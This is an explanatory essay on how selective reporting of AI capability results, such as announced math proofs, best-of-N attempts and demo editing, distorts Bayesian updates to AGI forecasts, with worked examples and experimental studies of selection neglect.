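# Selection effects in the capability evidence used to update AGI forecasts

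## How evidence of AI progress reaches a forecaster

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people across most cognitive work. Forecasters disagree about when it will arrive, and to some extent about what would count as AGI, but they revise their estimates using much the same evidence: test scores, demonstrations, and reports that a model has done something no model had done before. Other people select most of this evidence before forecasters see it. AI companies decide which successes to announce, researchers decide which problems to try, and editors decide which announcements to cover. A *selection effect* is the distortion that arises when people see only part of the evidence and that part is not a random sample.

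### Ten theorems for $2,000

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on 1 August 2026, presents new results on ten research problems, from sphere packing to lattice cryptography. By the company's account, nobody had made progress on the main question in any of them for at least a decade. An internal version of Astra, which was then OpenAI's next major model, found the arguments. The tokens it needed (the units of text AI companies bill for) would have cost roughly $2,000 in total. The model then wrote each argument in Lean, a programming language that lets software check a proof step by step.

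OpenAI called the ten results "a selection" but did not say how many problems the model had tried, how often it had tried each one, or what the failures cost. Willison (2026) noted the same day that the count of failures was missing. In Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*, Senén Barro Ameneiro, a computer scientist at the University of Santiago de Compostela, compared this to a lottery, where a 20-euro ticket that wins 20,000 euros looks different if the buyer spent 5,000 euros on tickets. He added that a theorem is worth the same either way. That is true, but a forecaster deciding whether to bring an AGI date forward is estimating the model's ability, and that estimate depends on the number of attempts. Ten solutions from twelve problems would mean the model can do research mathematics almost on demand, while ten from five thousand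 would mean it had searched through many problems to find a few it could solve.

A month later, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reported AI models' failures as well as their successes. Tom Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and Thomas Bloom is a mathematician who catalogues problems posed by Paul Erdős. Bloom picked 68 of these problems that were still unsolved and that he thought difficult and interesting. Five AI models each got one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, and the other four models solved none.

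The benchmark used different problems from OpenAI's and counted only finished Lean proofs produced within the budget, so the 3% can't be used as the success rate that OpenAI left out. The benchmark was also limited to problems that were still unsolved. Two of the August results had settled Erdős problems 146 and 183, which Adamczewski and Bloom count among the famous ones, so neither could be included. The 3% went out of date about five weeks after it appeared, when OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts from a newer internal model on 6 October. Epoch AI credits that release with solving many of the benchmark's problems.

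### What it means to move a forecast

An AGI forecast is a probability distribution over dates. It assigns a probability to each year or period, with some left over for "much later or never". The single date in a headline is often the median, the date by which the forecaster gives AGI an even chance of arriving. Suppose a forecaster puts 20% on arrival by the end of 2030, 40% on 2031 to 2040, and 40% on anything after that. The 20% is the *prior* for the hypothesis "AGI by the end of 2030", meaning its probability before new evidence comes in.

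The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a piece of evidence bears on a hypothesis. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' rule, written in odds, then needs one multiplication:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{AGI by 2030})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{no AGI by 2030})}$$

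A prior of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. If the forecaster judges a report twice as probable in a world where AGI arrives by 2030 as in one where it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 2 and the odds become 2 to 4, which is a *posterior* probability of 33%. The move from 20% to 33% is the *update*. If the two later periods keep their relative proportions, each of the three periods now has a probability of one third. If the middle period's probability is spread evenly over its ten years, the median moves from the middle of 2038 to the end of 2035.

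So even a likelihood ratio of 2 brings the date forward by two and a half years. A ratio of 1.2 would raise the 20% only to 23%, a ratio of 1 would leave it unchanged, and a ratio of one half would cut it to 11%. When people argue about whether an AI result is "hype", they are usually disagreeing, in effect, about the likelihood ratio.

The evidence in the formula has to be what the forecaster observed. On 1 August that was an announcement of ten successes, not a model reliably solving problems of this kind. To get from the announcement to a date for AGI, the forecaster has to infer the model's ability from the announcement, and then infer from that ability when AGI will arrive. Much of the error from selection arises in the first inference. The second is difficult for a different reason, which is that software can check a proof but most work can't be checked that way.

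### From ability to headline

The path starts with what AI systems can do, and "ability" is too simple a word for that. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Tao (2026) writes the claim about AI capability as a template: some tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, will accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of quality. A headline typically specifies two or three of these details and leaves the reader to guess the others.

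The earliest filter is task choice. Models are good at "scouring big lists of problems for low-hanging fruit", Tao said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), and the Erdős problems are such a list. Adamczewski and Bloom report that many of those AI has solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. Others had been the subject of many papers, and Bloom calls their solution a watershed. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 problems on Bloom's site went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, in some cases only because someone had found or checked a solution from years before. A count of "Erdős problems solved" does not separate these cases.

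A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. It gives people who want to impress less choice over which tasks to show, but *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) warns that benchmark designers may pick examples that favour particular kinds of system. Developers can also tune a model to tasks they have already seen. To guard against this, a *held-out test* uses tasks the developer has not seen. In the First Proof project, which Tao describes, mathematicians contribute problems they have solved but whose solutions they have never posted online. The second batch tested four AI systems on ten problems, and seven of the problems received a passing solution from at least one system.

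"At least one" is worth a second look, because it brings in the next filter, the choice of attempts. *Best-of-N* means reporting only the best of N attempts, model versions or settings. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^N,$$

so that a 5% chance per try becomes 81% over 32 tries. In practice the gain runs out sooner, since some problems stay out of reach however often a model tries. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes 32 runs of the older model GPT-5 on a set of hard mathematics problems. The share solved at least once appeared to level off below 50%. Pooling every run of every model to hand gave 57%.

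What would undo the distortion is the *denominator*, the full number of attempts behind a reported number of successes. The Erdős test shows how much can hang on it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also reports a looser set of extra attempts with Astra, on larger budgets and in varied set-ups, which raised the tally from two problems to five. Adding up the cheapest successful attempt on each of the five gives about $1,600. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. A press release with the first figure and without the second would contain no false statement. (None of this shows that OpenAI's $2,000 hides a ratio of that size; without a denominator, nobody outside the company can tell.)

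Every test runs the model inside a *harness*, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and sets its retries and limits on time or money. Changing the harness can change the score, so whoever picks the test conditions has some control over the result. A comparison can mislead because one model got a better prompt, a practice that *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, 2024) documented. Human help can also contribute to a result. If a mathematician steers the model away from dead ends, the success is partly the mathematician's. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that most of the prompts behind announced results remain unpublished.

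After the runs, someone decides what to publish. As Tao puts it, "successes are announced and failures are not". On 21 September 2026, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* claimed that a new internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that OpenAI did not say which ones. The October release partly remedied this selective reporting by including the approximate number of problems attempted. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model, and it published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results.

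Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, which is a far better starting point than "more than 100" but is not a success rate. A family can contain several results, and International Business Times Australia describes the manuscripts as those OpenAI judged significant enough to publish, so the model may have solved more. It may also have solved fewer, because Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) notes that several papers have since been retracted or amended. OpenAI also did not release the prompts or the computing time for each problem, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

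Some filters on this path may have little effect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, found no statistically significant evidence that developers optimise for particular benchmarks or report them strategically.

Amplification is the last stage, where the fewest people involved have seen the data. News outlets and social networks pass on only some published results, usually those that make large claims. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced "a new era of discovery" on X the day after the October release. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes a mathematician who wrote that one of the results would earn a human an instant Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. A forecaster who follows the subject through such posts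 sees the strongest claims before referees have had time to read the proofs.

### Selected is not the same as false

Selection affects which true results reach a forecaster. It differs from fabrication, where someone reports a result that never occurred, and from *contamination*, where the answers to a test were in the model's training data, so the model may reproduce them instead of working them out. A proof checker such as Lean guards against false proofs, and a problem that is really open guards against contamination because it has no complete published solution for a model to copy. Even with both safeguards, a forecaster can't tell how many other problems the model failed to solve. OpenAI's August results had both but did not include the number of problems attempted.

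*Filtered evidence* is the usual term on LessWrong, a discussion forum, for evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. According to LessWrong, such evidence may mislead badly but is still useful to a careful reader. For example, one verified solution to a famous problem shows that a model can solve such a problem at least once, even if many other attempts failed. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* uses the term "existence proof" for announced results of this kind. These results don't show how common such successes are.

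Correcting for selection can also move a forecast earlier. The Erdős benchmark has a filter too, and it probably hides ability. OpenAI's model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in an 18-page text, but the Lean version that followed, Epoch AI notes, ran to 1.2 million lines. A model that had found such an argument could easily use up $300 before finishing the formal proof. A forecaster who discounts every company announcement and takes every low benchmark score at face value replaces one bias with another. The forecaster has to judge how much each report should move the forecast, and in which direction, given the filter it came through.

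## How a reporting rule changes the size of an update

A forecaster who reads that an AI model has proved a theorem learns that the model proved it, and also that somebody chose to announce it. A *reporting rule* is the rule, stated or not, that decides which results people publish and which they keep back. Bayes' rule can handle this choice without any new machinery, so long as the forecaster updates on what actually happened, which is that this particular report arrived. For a hypothesis *H*, the likelihood ratio is then

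$$\frac{P(\text{report} \mid H,\ \text{reporting rule})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{not } H,\ \text{reporting rule})}$$

Changing the rule can turn strong evidence for a hypothesis into evidence against it, even if every word of the report is true.

### Three heads out of ten flips

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007), who writes about rationality and AI, describes a biased coin that is equally likely to be one that lands heads two-thirds of the time or one that lands heads one-third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully says that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky argues that the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

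Davis (2019), in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, compares two rules for reporting ten flips of a coin that is equally likely to be biased towards heads or towards tails. Under both rules, the listener hears that flips four, six and nine were heads. If the speaker would have reported those three flips however they landed, the probability that the coin favours heads rises from 50% to 89%, because each head is twice as probable from the heads-biased coin and three heads give a ratio of 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1. If the speaker reports every head and nothing else, the listener can work out that the other seven flips were tails. Each tail halves the ratio, which ends up at 1 to 16, and the probability falls to 6%.

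A rule between these two is closer to how people promote things. Suppose the speaker wants the coin to look heads-biased and names three heads whenever there are at least three to name. The report then shows only that the ten flips included at least three heads. That happens 99.7% of the time with the heads-biased coin and 70% of the time with the other, a ratio of about 1.4, so the probability that the coin is heads-biased rises to 59%. The same true report can therefore support a probability of 89%, 59% or 6%, depending on the rule the speaker followed.

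Yudkowsky's other illustration is the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks door 1 of three, knowing that one room holds $100,000, and the host opens door 2 to reveal an empty room. The contestant sees the same empty room whatever rule the host follows, but whether to switch to door 3 depends on that rule. If the host always opens an empty room that the contestant didn't pick, the contestant should switch, because door 3 has a two-thirds chance of hiding the money. If the host always opens door 2 regardless of what is behind it, the two remaining doors are equally good. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the money, switching always loses.

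Davis adds that selective reporting never misleads a listener who knows the speaker's rule, but it can badly mislead one who is wrong about the rule. For example, a coin that lands heads 99% of the time will produce about 100 tails in ten thousand flips. A listener who hears only about those 100 tails and trusts the speaker to be impartial will conclude that the coin almost always lands tails.

### One success in twenty tries

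The same arithmetic applies to an AI announcement. Suppose a forecaster thinks a new system has a 20% chance of being strong, meaning it succeeds on 50% of attempts at some kind of hard problem, and is otherwise weak, meaning it succeeds on 5%. The developer names one problem in advance, runs the system once, and reports that it succeeded. A strong system is ten times as likely as a weak one to produce that report, so the likelihood ratio is 10, and the forecaster should now give the system a 71% chance of being strong.

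Suppose instead that the developer lets the system try 20 times and announces a success if at least one attempt succeeds. By the best-of-N formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, the chance of an announcement is almost 100% for the strong system and 64% for the weak one. The ratio falls to about 1.6, which moves the forecaster only from 20% to 28%.

| Tries before the announcement | Strong system succeeds at least once | Weak system succeeds at least once | Likelihood ratio |
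|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| 2 | 75% | 10% | 7.7 |
| 5 | 97% | 23% | 4.3 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% | 2.5 |
| 20 | almost 100% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 50 | almost 100% | 92% | 1.1 |

Most of the loss comes early, since five tries are enough to cut the ratio by more than half. After 50 tries the announcement carries almost no information, because either system would very probably have produced it. (If the developer reports a score instead of a success, picking the best of many runs inflates the score for the same reason.)

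Disclosing the number of successes can reverse the direction of an update as well as restore the lost evidence. If the developer in the 20-try case said that exactly one attempt had succeeded, the likelihood ratio would be about 20,000 to 1 against the strong system, which would hardly ever do so badly. Ten successes out of 20 would favour it by about 16 million to 1. A reader told only that there was "at least one success" has to average over all the counts that fit, including these two.

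The formula holds only if the attempts are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose the weak system always solves the same 5% of problems in some field and never solves the rest, while the strong system does the same with 50%. Twenty attempts at one problem are then worth no more than one attempt, and the ratio stays at 10. One attempt at each of twenty different problems brings it back to 1.6. A forecaster therefore needs to know how many separate chances of success the developer gave the system, which may be fewer than the number of attempts.

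Usually the forecaster doesn't know the rule at all, as was the case with OpenAI's ten theorems in August. The way to deal with this is to give each possible rule a probability and average the *likelihoods* before dividing. If one pre-specified try and the best of 20 are equally likely, then

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.50 + 0.5 \times 1.00}{0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.64} \approx 2.2$$

The looser 20-try rule produces announcements far more often, especially when the system is weak, so an announcement is itself evidence that this rule was in use. If the system is weak, there is a 93% chance that the announcement came from the 20-try rule. Averaging the two ratios, 10 and 1.6, to get 5.8 would be a mistake because it ignores this evidence.

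Even a small suspicion that the developer made many attempts therefore has a large effect on the update. A forecaster who is 90% sure that the developer made a single pre-specified attempt, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it made 20, should use a likelihood ratio of about 5 instead of 10.

Reading more sources doesn't necessarily help either. Davis notes that if one reporter favours heads, readers can detect her bias by comparing her reports with the others'. But if the same incentives act on everyone, the reports will agree and all lean the same way, even if each reporter is trying to be honest. If ten companies all announced their successes and kept quiet about their failures, a reader who assumed that they chose what to report independently and impartially would see ten confirmations.

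### When silence is evidence

In Davis's second coin case, most of the update came from the flips the speaker didn't mention. A developer's silence can be informative in the same way, and a well-known argument in economics implies that it should reveal everything the developer is withholding. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, about sellers who know the quality of their goods.

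Suppose each AI developer knows how its model scored on a test and can only publish the true score or say nothing. Before anyone publishes, every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely. If readers assumed that silent developers had the average score of 50, every developer with a score above 50 would publish. The silent ones would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too, and the average would fall again. This continues until only a developer with a score of zero has no reason to publish. Economists call this process *unravelling*. By the end, readers know every score, so developers can't hide bad results by staying silent.

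The argument breaks down if readers can't tell whether a score exists, as the accounting researcher Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer ran the test, and one that didn't run it has nothing to publish. Silence may then have an innocent explanation, and unravelling stops at a score of about 41. Developers with higher scores publish. Those with lower scores stay silent, and readers can't distinguish them from developers that never ran the test, so they rightly give any silent developer an expected score of 41. The cut-off falls as readers become more certain that a result exists, to 33 if the chance that the developer ran the test is 75% and to 9 if it is 99%.

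AI developers' reporting falls at both ends of this range. When nearly every company reports a particular benchmark, readers can be fairly sure that a company that omits it ran it and didn't like the score. But companies also try models on unsolved problems in private. Outsiders don't know which problems a company tried, so they can infer very little from the absence of a reported result on any one problem.

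If outsiders know that the developer made 20 independent attempts and would have announced any success, silence favours the weak system over the strong one by more than 300,000 to 1. If they know of only one attempt, the ratio is 1.9 to 1. If they think there is a 10% chance of one attempt and a 90% chance of none, silence barely changes their estimate. A forecaster who discounts an announcement because the developer probably made many attempts should, to be consistent, give more weight to silence from a developer known to have made as many.

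Unravelling also depends on readers treating silence as bad news, and many don't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) studied this in a laboratory game between a sender with private information and a receiver without it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were correct on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't sceptical enough about undisclosed information, so senders benefited from withholding it. A column on the economics site VoxEU concludes that policymakers "should help customers to understand the sound of silence".

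A developer whose readers react like those receivers would have little reason to publish a poor score. One advantage of a test such as FrontierMath Erdős is that it also reports failures, so readers don't have to interpret a missing score.

### When weak evidence lowers a belief

Selected evidence can also count against the claim it is meant to support. The independent writer Gwern Branwen explains how in the essay *Biased information as anti-information*. If someone draws arguments for a claim at random, any argument that is better than expected should raise belief in the claim. But advocates lead with their best arguments, so a listener learns from each one that those left out are probably worse.

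A chat log in the essay includes a worked example in which the strength of arguments follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.2. The mean is 1.05 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false. An advocate has ten arguments and presents the best four, with strengths of 1.10, 1.09, 1.08 and 1.07. All four are above the mean in either case, and a listener who took them for a random sample would get a likelihood ratio of 2.3 in favour of the claim.

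But the advocate has six more arguments, and all of them must be weaker than 1.07. An argument has a 54% chance of being that weak if the claim is true and a 73% chance if it is false, so each unseen argument multiplies the ratio by about 0.74. Six of them bring it down to 0.40, so the listener should believe the claim *less* than before. If the advocate has only six arguments in total and leaves out two, the ratio is 1.29 and the same four arguments support the claim. The ratio falls below 1 when three or more arguments are unseen.

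If a company runs a model on thousands of open problems and the model solves four minor ones, a forecaster who expected more from a search of that size should lower their estimate of the model's capability. If a mathematician gets the same four results after trying the model on six problems in one afternoon, the forecaster should raise the estimate.

The order of events matters too. In the comments under his essay, Yudkowsky describes listening to an advocate who has an unknown number of points to make. Each point raises the listener's belief in the claim, including the first, since the advocate might have had none. Belief falls when the advocate stops, since there might have been more points to come. By this reasoning, if a company is likely to publish more, its first announcement shouldn't count against its model merely because it is short.

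This reasoning depends on the advocate knowing which arguments are best and wanting to use them. In the chat, Branwen himself asks what would follow if the advocates were biased towards giving only bad arguments. A developer might withhold its best results to protect a commercial lead, and its model could then be more capable than a modest announcement suggests.

Branwen suggested that the model might explain the *backfire effect*, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler's finding that correcting a false belief can strengthen it. Believing it more strongly might be rational if the correction was weaker than the listener expected. But the finding has not replicated well. Branwen quotes the abstract of a later study by Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, who ran five experiments with more than 10,100 participants on 52 issues and found no correction that backfired. The model still correctly describes how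 listeners should update, but there is little sign that they update this way.

People can also abuse this reasoning by dismissing unwelcome evidence because somebody selected it, which Yudkowsky warns against. He points out that someone who already knows the arguments on both sides has no reason to infer from an opponent's argument that unseen evidence supports their own side, and that the opponent's facts are still facts. A sceptic who calls OpenAI's ten theorems cherry-picked has a reason to lower the likelihood ratio, but would need some estimate of the number of attempts to show that it was close to 1.

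### Do people correct for selection?

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) reports an experiment in which participants had everything they needed to make the correction. Their task, in a laboratory at the University of Bonn, was to estimate the average of six random draws from the set 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one draw and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them more of the draws, favouring those on the side they had guessed. If they had guessed high, it showed every remaining draw above 100, and added lower ones only if needed to reach a minimum of three. Participants then estimated the average, and Enke paid them according to how close they came.

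The instructions explained how the computer chose what to show, and participants had to answer questions about this correctly before they could start. Someone who had guessed high could work out that any missing draw was 50, 70 or 90, and so 70 on average. The 74 people in the main condition had to make that inference themselves. The 38 in the control group saw a 70 or a 130 in place of each missing draw, which gave them the same information without requiring the inference.

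In one of the eight tasks, the first draw was 150, the computer then showed 110, 150 and 110, and the two missing draws were 50 and 90. The four visible draws average 130, and counting each missing draw as 70 lowers the estimate to 110. The median answer was 110 in the control group and 120 in the main condition. Enke rated all the answers on a scale where 0 means full correction for the missing draws and 1 means no correction. Participants in the main condition scored between 0.4 and 0.6 higher than the control group, depending on the statistical method.

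Few people made the roughly halfway correction which that average suggests. Enke classified individuals from the main condition and two variants of it, and found that 60% most often answered either as a perfect Bayesian would or as if the missing draws didn't exist. The figure was 87% among people whose answers followed a stable pattern. A crowd's average forecast may therefore combine forecasts from people who adjust properly for selection and people who don't adjust at all.

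Other variants suggest why the second group went wrong. In one, the computer chose which draws to show at random, so there was no selection to correct for, yet many participants still averaged only the draws they could see. Two other conditions differed only in how varied the visible numbers were. In both, anyone who had guessed high knew that each missing draw was exactly 70. People neglected the missing draws more when the visible numbers were more varied, although the correction was no harder. Enke concludes that the unseen draws often didn't come to mind, particularly when people were busy with the arithmetic. An on-screen reminder to think about the unseen draws cut the neglect by about half.

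One group first did six practice tasks with feedback, learning the true answer after each pair, but its members showed no sign of neglecting the missing draws less afterwards. AGI forecasters get far less feedback, since nobody can yet tell them the right date.

*Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) proves that a visible-average rule of this kind follows exactly from Bayes' rule for someone who believes that the choice of what to show did not depend on the truth or on the values themselves. The listener who arrives at 8 to 1 in the coin puzzle believes this. Such a person may examine each piece of evidence carefully, reading the proofs and checking the test conditions, yet never ask why these results were the ones published.

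It is uncertain how far any of this applies to AI forecasters. They know the subject, and many of them often talk about cherry-picking. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) argues that selection neglect is most likely when nothing in the data reminds people of the selection, and that making the missing data explicit should reduce it. Enke's reminder supports that. But forecasters usually know less about the selection than Enke's participants, who knew exactly how the computer chose and how many draws were missing. A long technical announcement also takes up a reader's attention, much as the varied numbers took up the participants'.

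Forecasters, like companies and journalists, can filter evidence. *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs* (2023) models people who don't register evidence below some threshold of strength. With the two AI systems from earlier, a success is 10 times as likely to come from the strong system as from the weak one, while a failure is only 1.9 times as likely to come from the weak one. Someone who notices only evidence with a ratio of at least 2 to 1 will register every success and no failures. Even if the system is weak and fails 19 times out of 20, this person will grow more confident with each success that it is strong. A complete public record of attempts wouldn't fix this on its own, because the forecaster would also have to add up many failures that are each weak evidence.

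### Is the filter too hard to model?

So far the forecaster has either known the reporting rule or had a short list of candidates. In a 2020 LessWrong post, *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, Abram Demski, who researches the theory of rational agents, objects that real filters aren't like that. His mathematical argument concerns what an ideal reasoner could do. Suppose Carol says X. To update perfectly on X and on the fact that Carol said it, a listener has to know why she said it, and in the worst case that could require knowing everything she will say in the future. The problem remains even if the listener's hypotheses include an accurate model of Carol.

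Whether a developer announces a result this week might depend on what a rival released last week, on a funding round, or on a better result it expects next month. No outsider can list all the possible reporting rules, let alone give each one a sensible probability.

This is a good reason to distrust precise-looking discounts, but a weaker reason to stop discounting. A forecaster who takes an announcement at face value is also modeling the filter, by assuming there isn't one. In the 20-try example, that assumption gives a ratio of 10, while the correct ratio is 1.6. The crude mixture of two rules gave 2.2, which is much closer.

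Sometimes the filter hardly matters, which a forecaster can check by trying extreme assumptions about the number of attempts. Suppose the weak system would solve a famous problem once in a million tries, while the strong system would solve it half the time. If the developer made 20 attempts before announcing a solution, the likelihood ratio is about 50,000. If it made 10,000 attempts, the ratio is still about 100. Selection weakens the evidence most when a weak system could plausibly have succeeded through luck and repeated attempts. Otherwise, the forecaster can take the result seriously without modelling the filter.

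People who filter evidence could also disclose their rule for doing so. Davis recommends that people who can't report everything because of social pressure at least explain what they tend to omit, so that readers can allow for it. A developer could likewise state how many problems it tried and what results it would have considered worth announcing. One commenter on Davis's post noted that a list of sensitive topics goes out of date as new topics become sensitive. A company's description of its rule could also go out of date, so it is more useful if the company commits to the rule before it sees the results.

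When a source doesn't state its reporting rule, a forecaster can look at how that kind of source has behaved in the past. The economist Robin Hanson suggested something like this in the first comment under Yudkowsky's essay, when he asked what filters doctors, lawyers, parents and teachers typically apply, and how much their testimony is therefore worth. For an AI developer, the forecaster can compare what it announced with later information about what it had tried.

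## Demonstrations and the failed attempts behind them

To judge how a source selects its results, a forecaster needs cases in which someone counted the failures as well as the successes. Few such cases come from product launches, but several come from mathematics, because anyone can run a model on a whole public list of unsolved problems and count both.

### What one success establishes

A demonstration shows that a result is possible with some amount of resources, which is a lot to learn if the result is hard enough. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a 166-page manuscript and a Lean proof that it says resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize problems. The manuscript describes a fluid that starts at rest and, under a smooth force, reaches unbounded speed in finite time. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics,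 reports that OpenAI had about 10,000 AI agents working at once, and that they produced about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. The institute called the problem "apparently" settled and said it would not hurry its evaluation. If the proof is correct, anyone who thought AI systems incapable of such a result was wrong.

A demonstration often doesn't show the success rate, the cost of the failed runs, how much a person steered the model, or whether the solution was new.

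The human share can be large. Tao started a community wiki that tracks AI contributions to the Erdős problems, and *From Solvers to Research* counts its entries up to 30 June 2026. An AI worked more or less alone on 57 problems for which nobody had found a comparable earlier result, people contributed significantly on 116, and someone had used AI to search the literature on 77. These categories overlap, some entries record partial or incorrect results, and the wiki doesn't give the number of problems people tried.

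A demonstration also does not show that a new model is better than an old one. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, a sceptical newsletter essay, objects that the announcement had no control, because OpenAI did not show that earlier models failed at the same problem. Without that comparison, the success might have come from trying Erdős problems until the model solved one, from better prompting, or from this problem being unusually easy. A mathematician then got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, already on public sale, to reproduce the result. That weakens the case for a sudden jump in ability inside OpenAI. But unless the mathematician supplied important hints, it also means that the public model was better than most people had realised, and a forecaster who had underestimated it should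 still update.

### Three product demonstrations

Some developers disclosed part of this information years ago. When OpenAI introduced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it showed a fluent news story about English-speaking unicorns and stated beside it that the text had taken ten tries, so readers could allow for the selection.

The editing in Google's Gemini video of December 2023 was harder for viewers to correct for. Google had given the model still images and written prompts, then shortened its answers and cut the delays. The video made the model appear to be chatting with someone in real time about what it saw through a camera, but no such conversation had taken place.

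The start-up Cognition launched Devin, an AI coding agent, in March 2024 with videos of it completing software jobs. In January 2025 Answer.AI, a small outside research lab, reported that it had tried Devin on 20 tasks of its own. Devin failed 14 and succeeded at 3, and the other 3 were inconclusive. The launch videos could all have been accurate, but a viewer who took them as typical would have expected far more than 3 successes in 20.

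All three systems are obsolete, and their scores don't indicate what current models can do. Developers still have the same choices when they prepare a launch.

### Tao's one or two percent

In a January post on Mastodon, Tao (2026) called the bias against reporting negative results one of the biggest statistical obstacles to judging AI tools. He wrote that people whose model makes no progress on a problem have little reason to report the failure, and that if they do report it, the news is less likely to spread.

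Tao praised Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, who were trying to fix this with a public database of leading language models' attempts at open problems, including the failures. From their records, Tao estimated that the true success rate on Erdős problems was "a percentage point or two", with the successes overwhelmingly among the easier problems.

Counting is laborious even with such a database. On the site, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, "solved" means only that the model claimed a solution. Reviewers can then label the attempt "incorrect", "known" if the model reproduced an existing result, "trivial", or "technicality" if the answer fits the wording of the problem but misses its point. Counting the "solved" marks without these labels would give a much higher figure.

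The estimate can also mean two different things. Tao's post presents it as a success rate, but The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* says he estimated that one to two percent of the open problems are simple enough for current tools to solve with minimal human help. Fifty attempts at each problem would solve about 64% of the list if a model had a 2% chance on every problem at every attempt, but still only 2% if just 2% of the problems were within reach. A forecaster who expects cheap computing to turn a low success rate into a high one is relying on the first interpretation.

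Tao also noticed that the more the AI contributes, the simpler the solution tends to be, which he attributed partly to selection. People can run an autonomous system on hundreds of obscure problems, many of which have easy solutions, while harder problems still need a mathematician to plan the argument. According to The Decoder, he also warned that Erdős problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude. A problem open for 50 years may never have had a serious attempt.

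Tao returned to the subject in his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. In the essay based on it, he complains that people have gathered most of the evidence outside controlled conditions and under non-scientific incentives. They often leave out the number of attempts, the computing power used, the amount of human scaffolding (the help and structure that people supply) and how much of the problem earlier literature had already covered. They also sometimes confuse whether a claim about AI is true with whether it would be desirable, a mistake that sceptics can make as easily as enthusiasts.

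Adamczewski and Bloom identify another shortcoming, the lack of comparisons between models. Unless someone runs different models on the same problems, nobody can tell when models first became able to solve them. This was also the objection to the unit distance announcement.

### From 700 problems to four

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), from a team led by Google DeepMind, gives the most detailed count of failures. The team ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think model, on all 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open in December 2025. Aletheia's verifier, which checks the agent's answers in ordinary mathematical language, passed 212 of the 700 answers as potentially correct.

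Mathematicians, most of them working outside their own specialities, then sorted through the 212 answers to narrow them down quickly, leaving 27 candidates for specialists to examine carefully. The team eventually graded 200 answers, judging 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, and found the other 12 too ambiguous to grade.

But only 13 of those 63 answers addressed the problem Erdős intended. Among the other 50, a few problem statements contained slips, some of them in Erdős's own papers. More often Aletheia, which nobody had told about the site's conventions, misinterpreted a technical term and solved an easier problem.

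For five of the 13, Aletheia found a published solution. For four more, it worked out a solution itself, but people later found an earlier one in the literature. The remaining four solutions appeared to be new, although two of them settled only part of a problem. The team's experts thought that none of the four deserved its own research paper and that some were at the level of student exercises. They singled out the solution to problem 1051 as having mild wider interest.

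A press office could truthfully have reported any of these figures:

| What counts as a success | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Technically correct answers, out of those graded | 63 of 200 | 31.5% |
| Answers to the intended problem, out of those graded | 13 of 200 | 6.5% |
| Answers to the intended problem, out of all problems tried | 13 of 700 | 1.9% |
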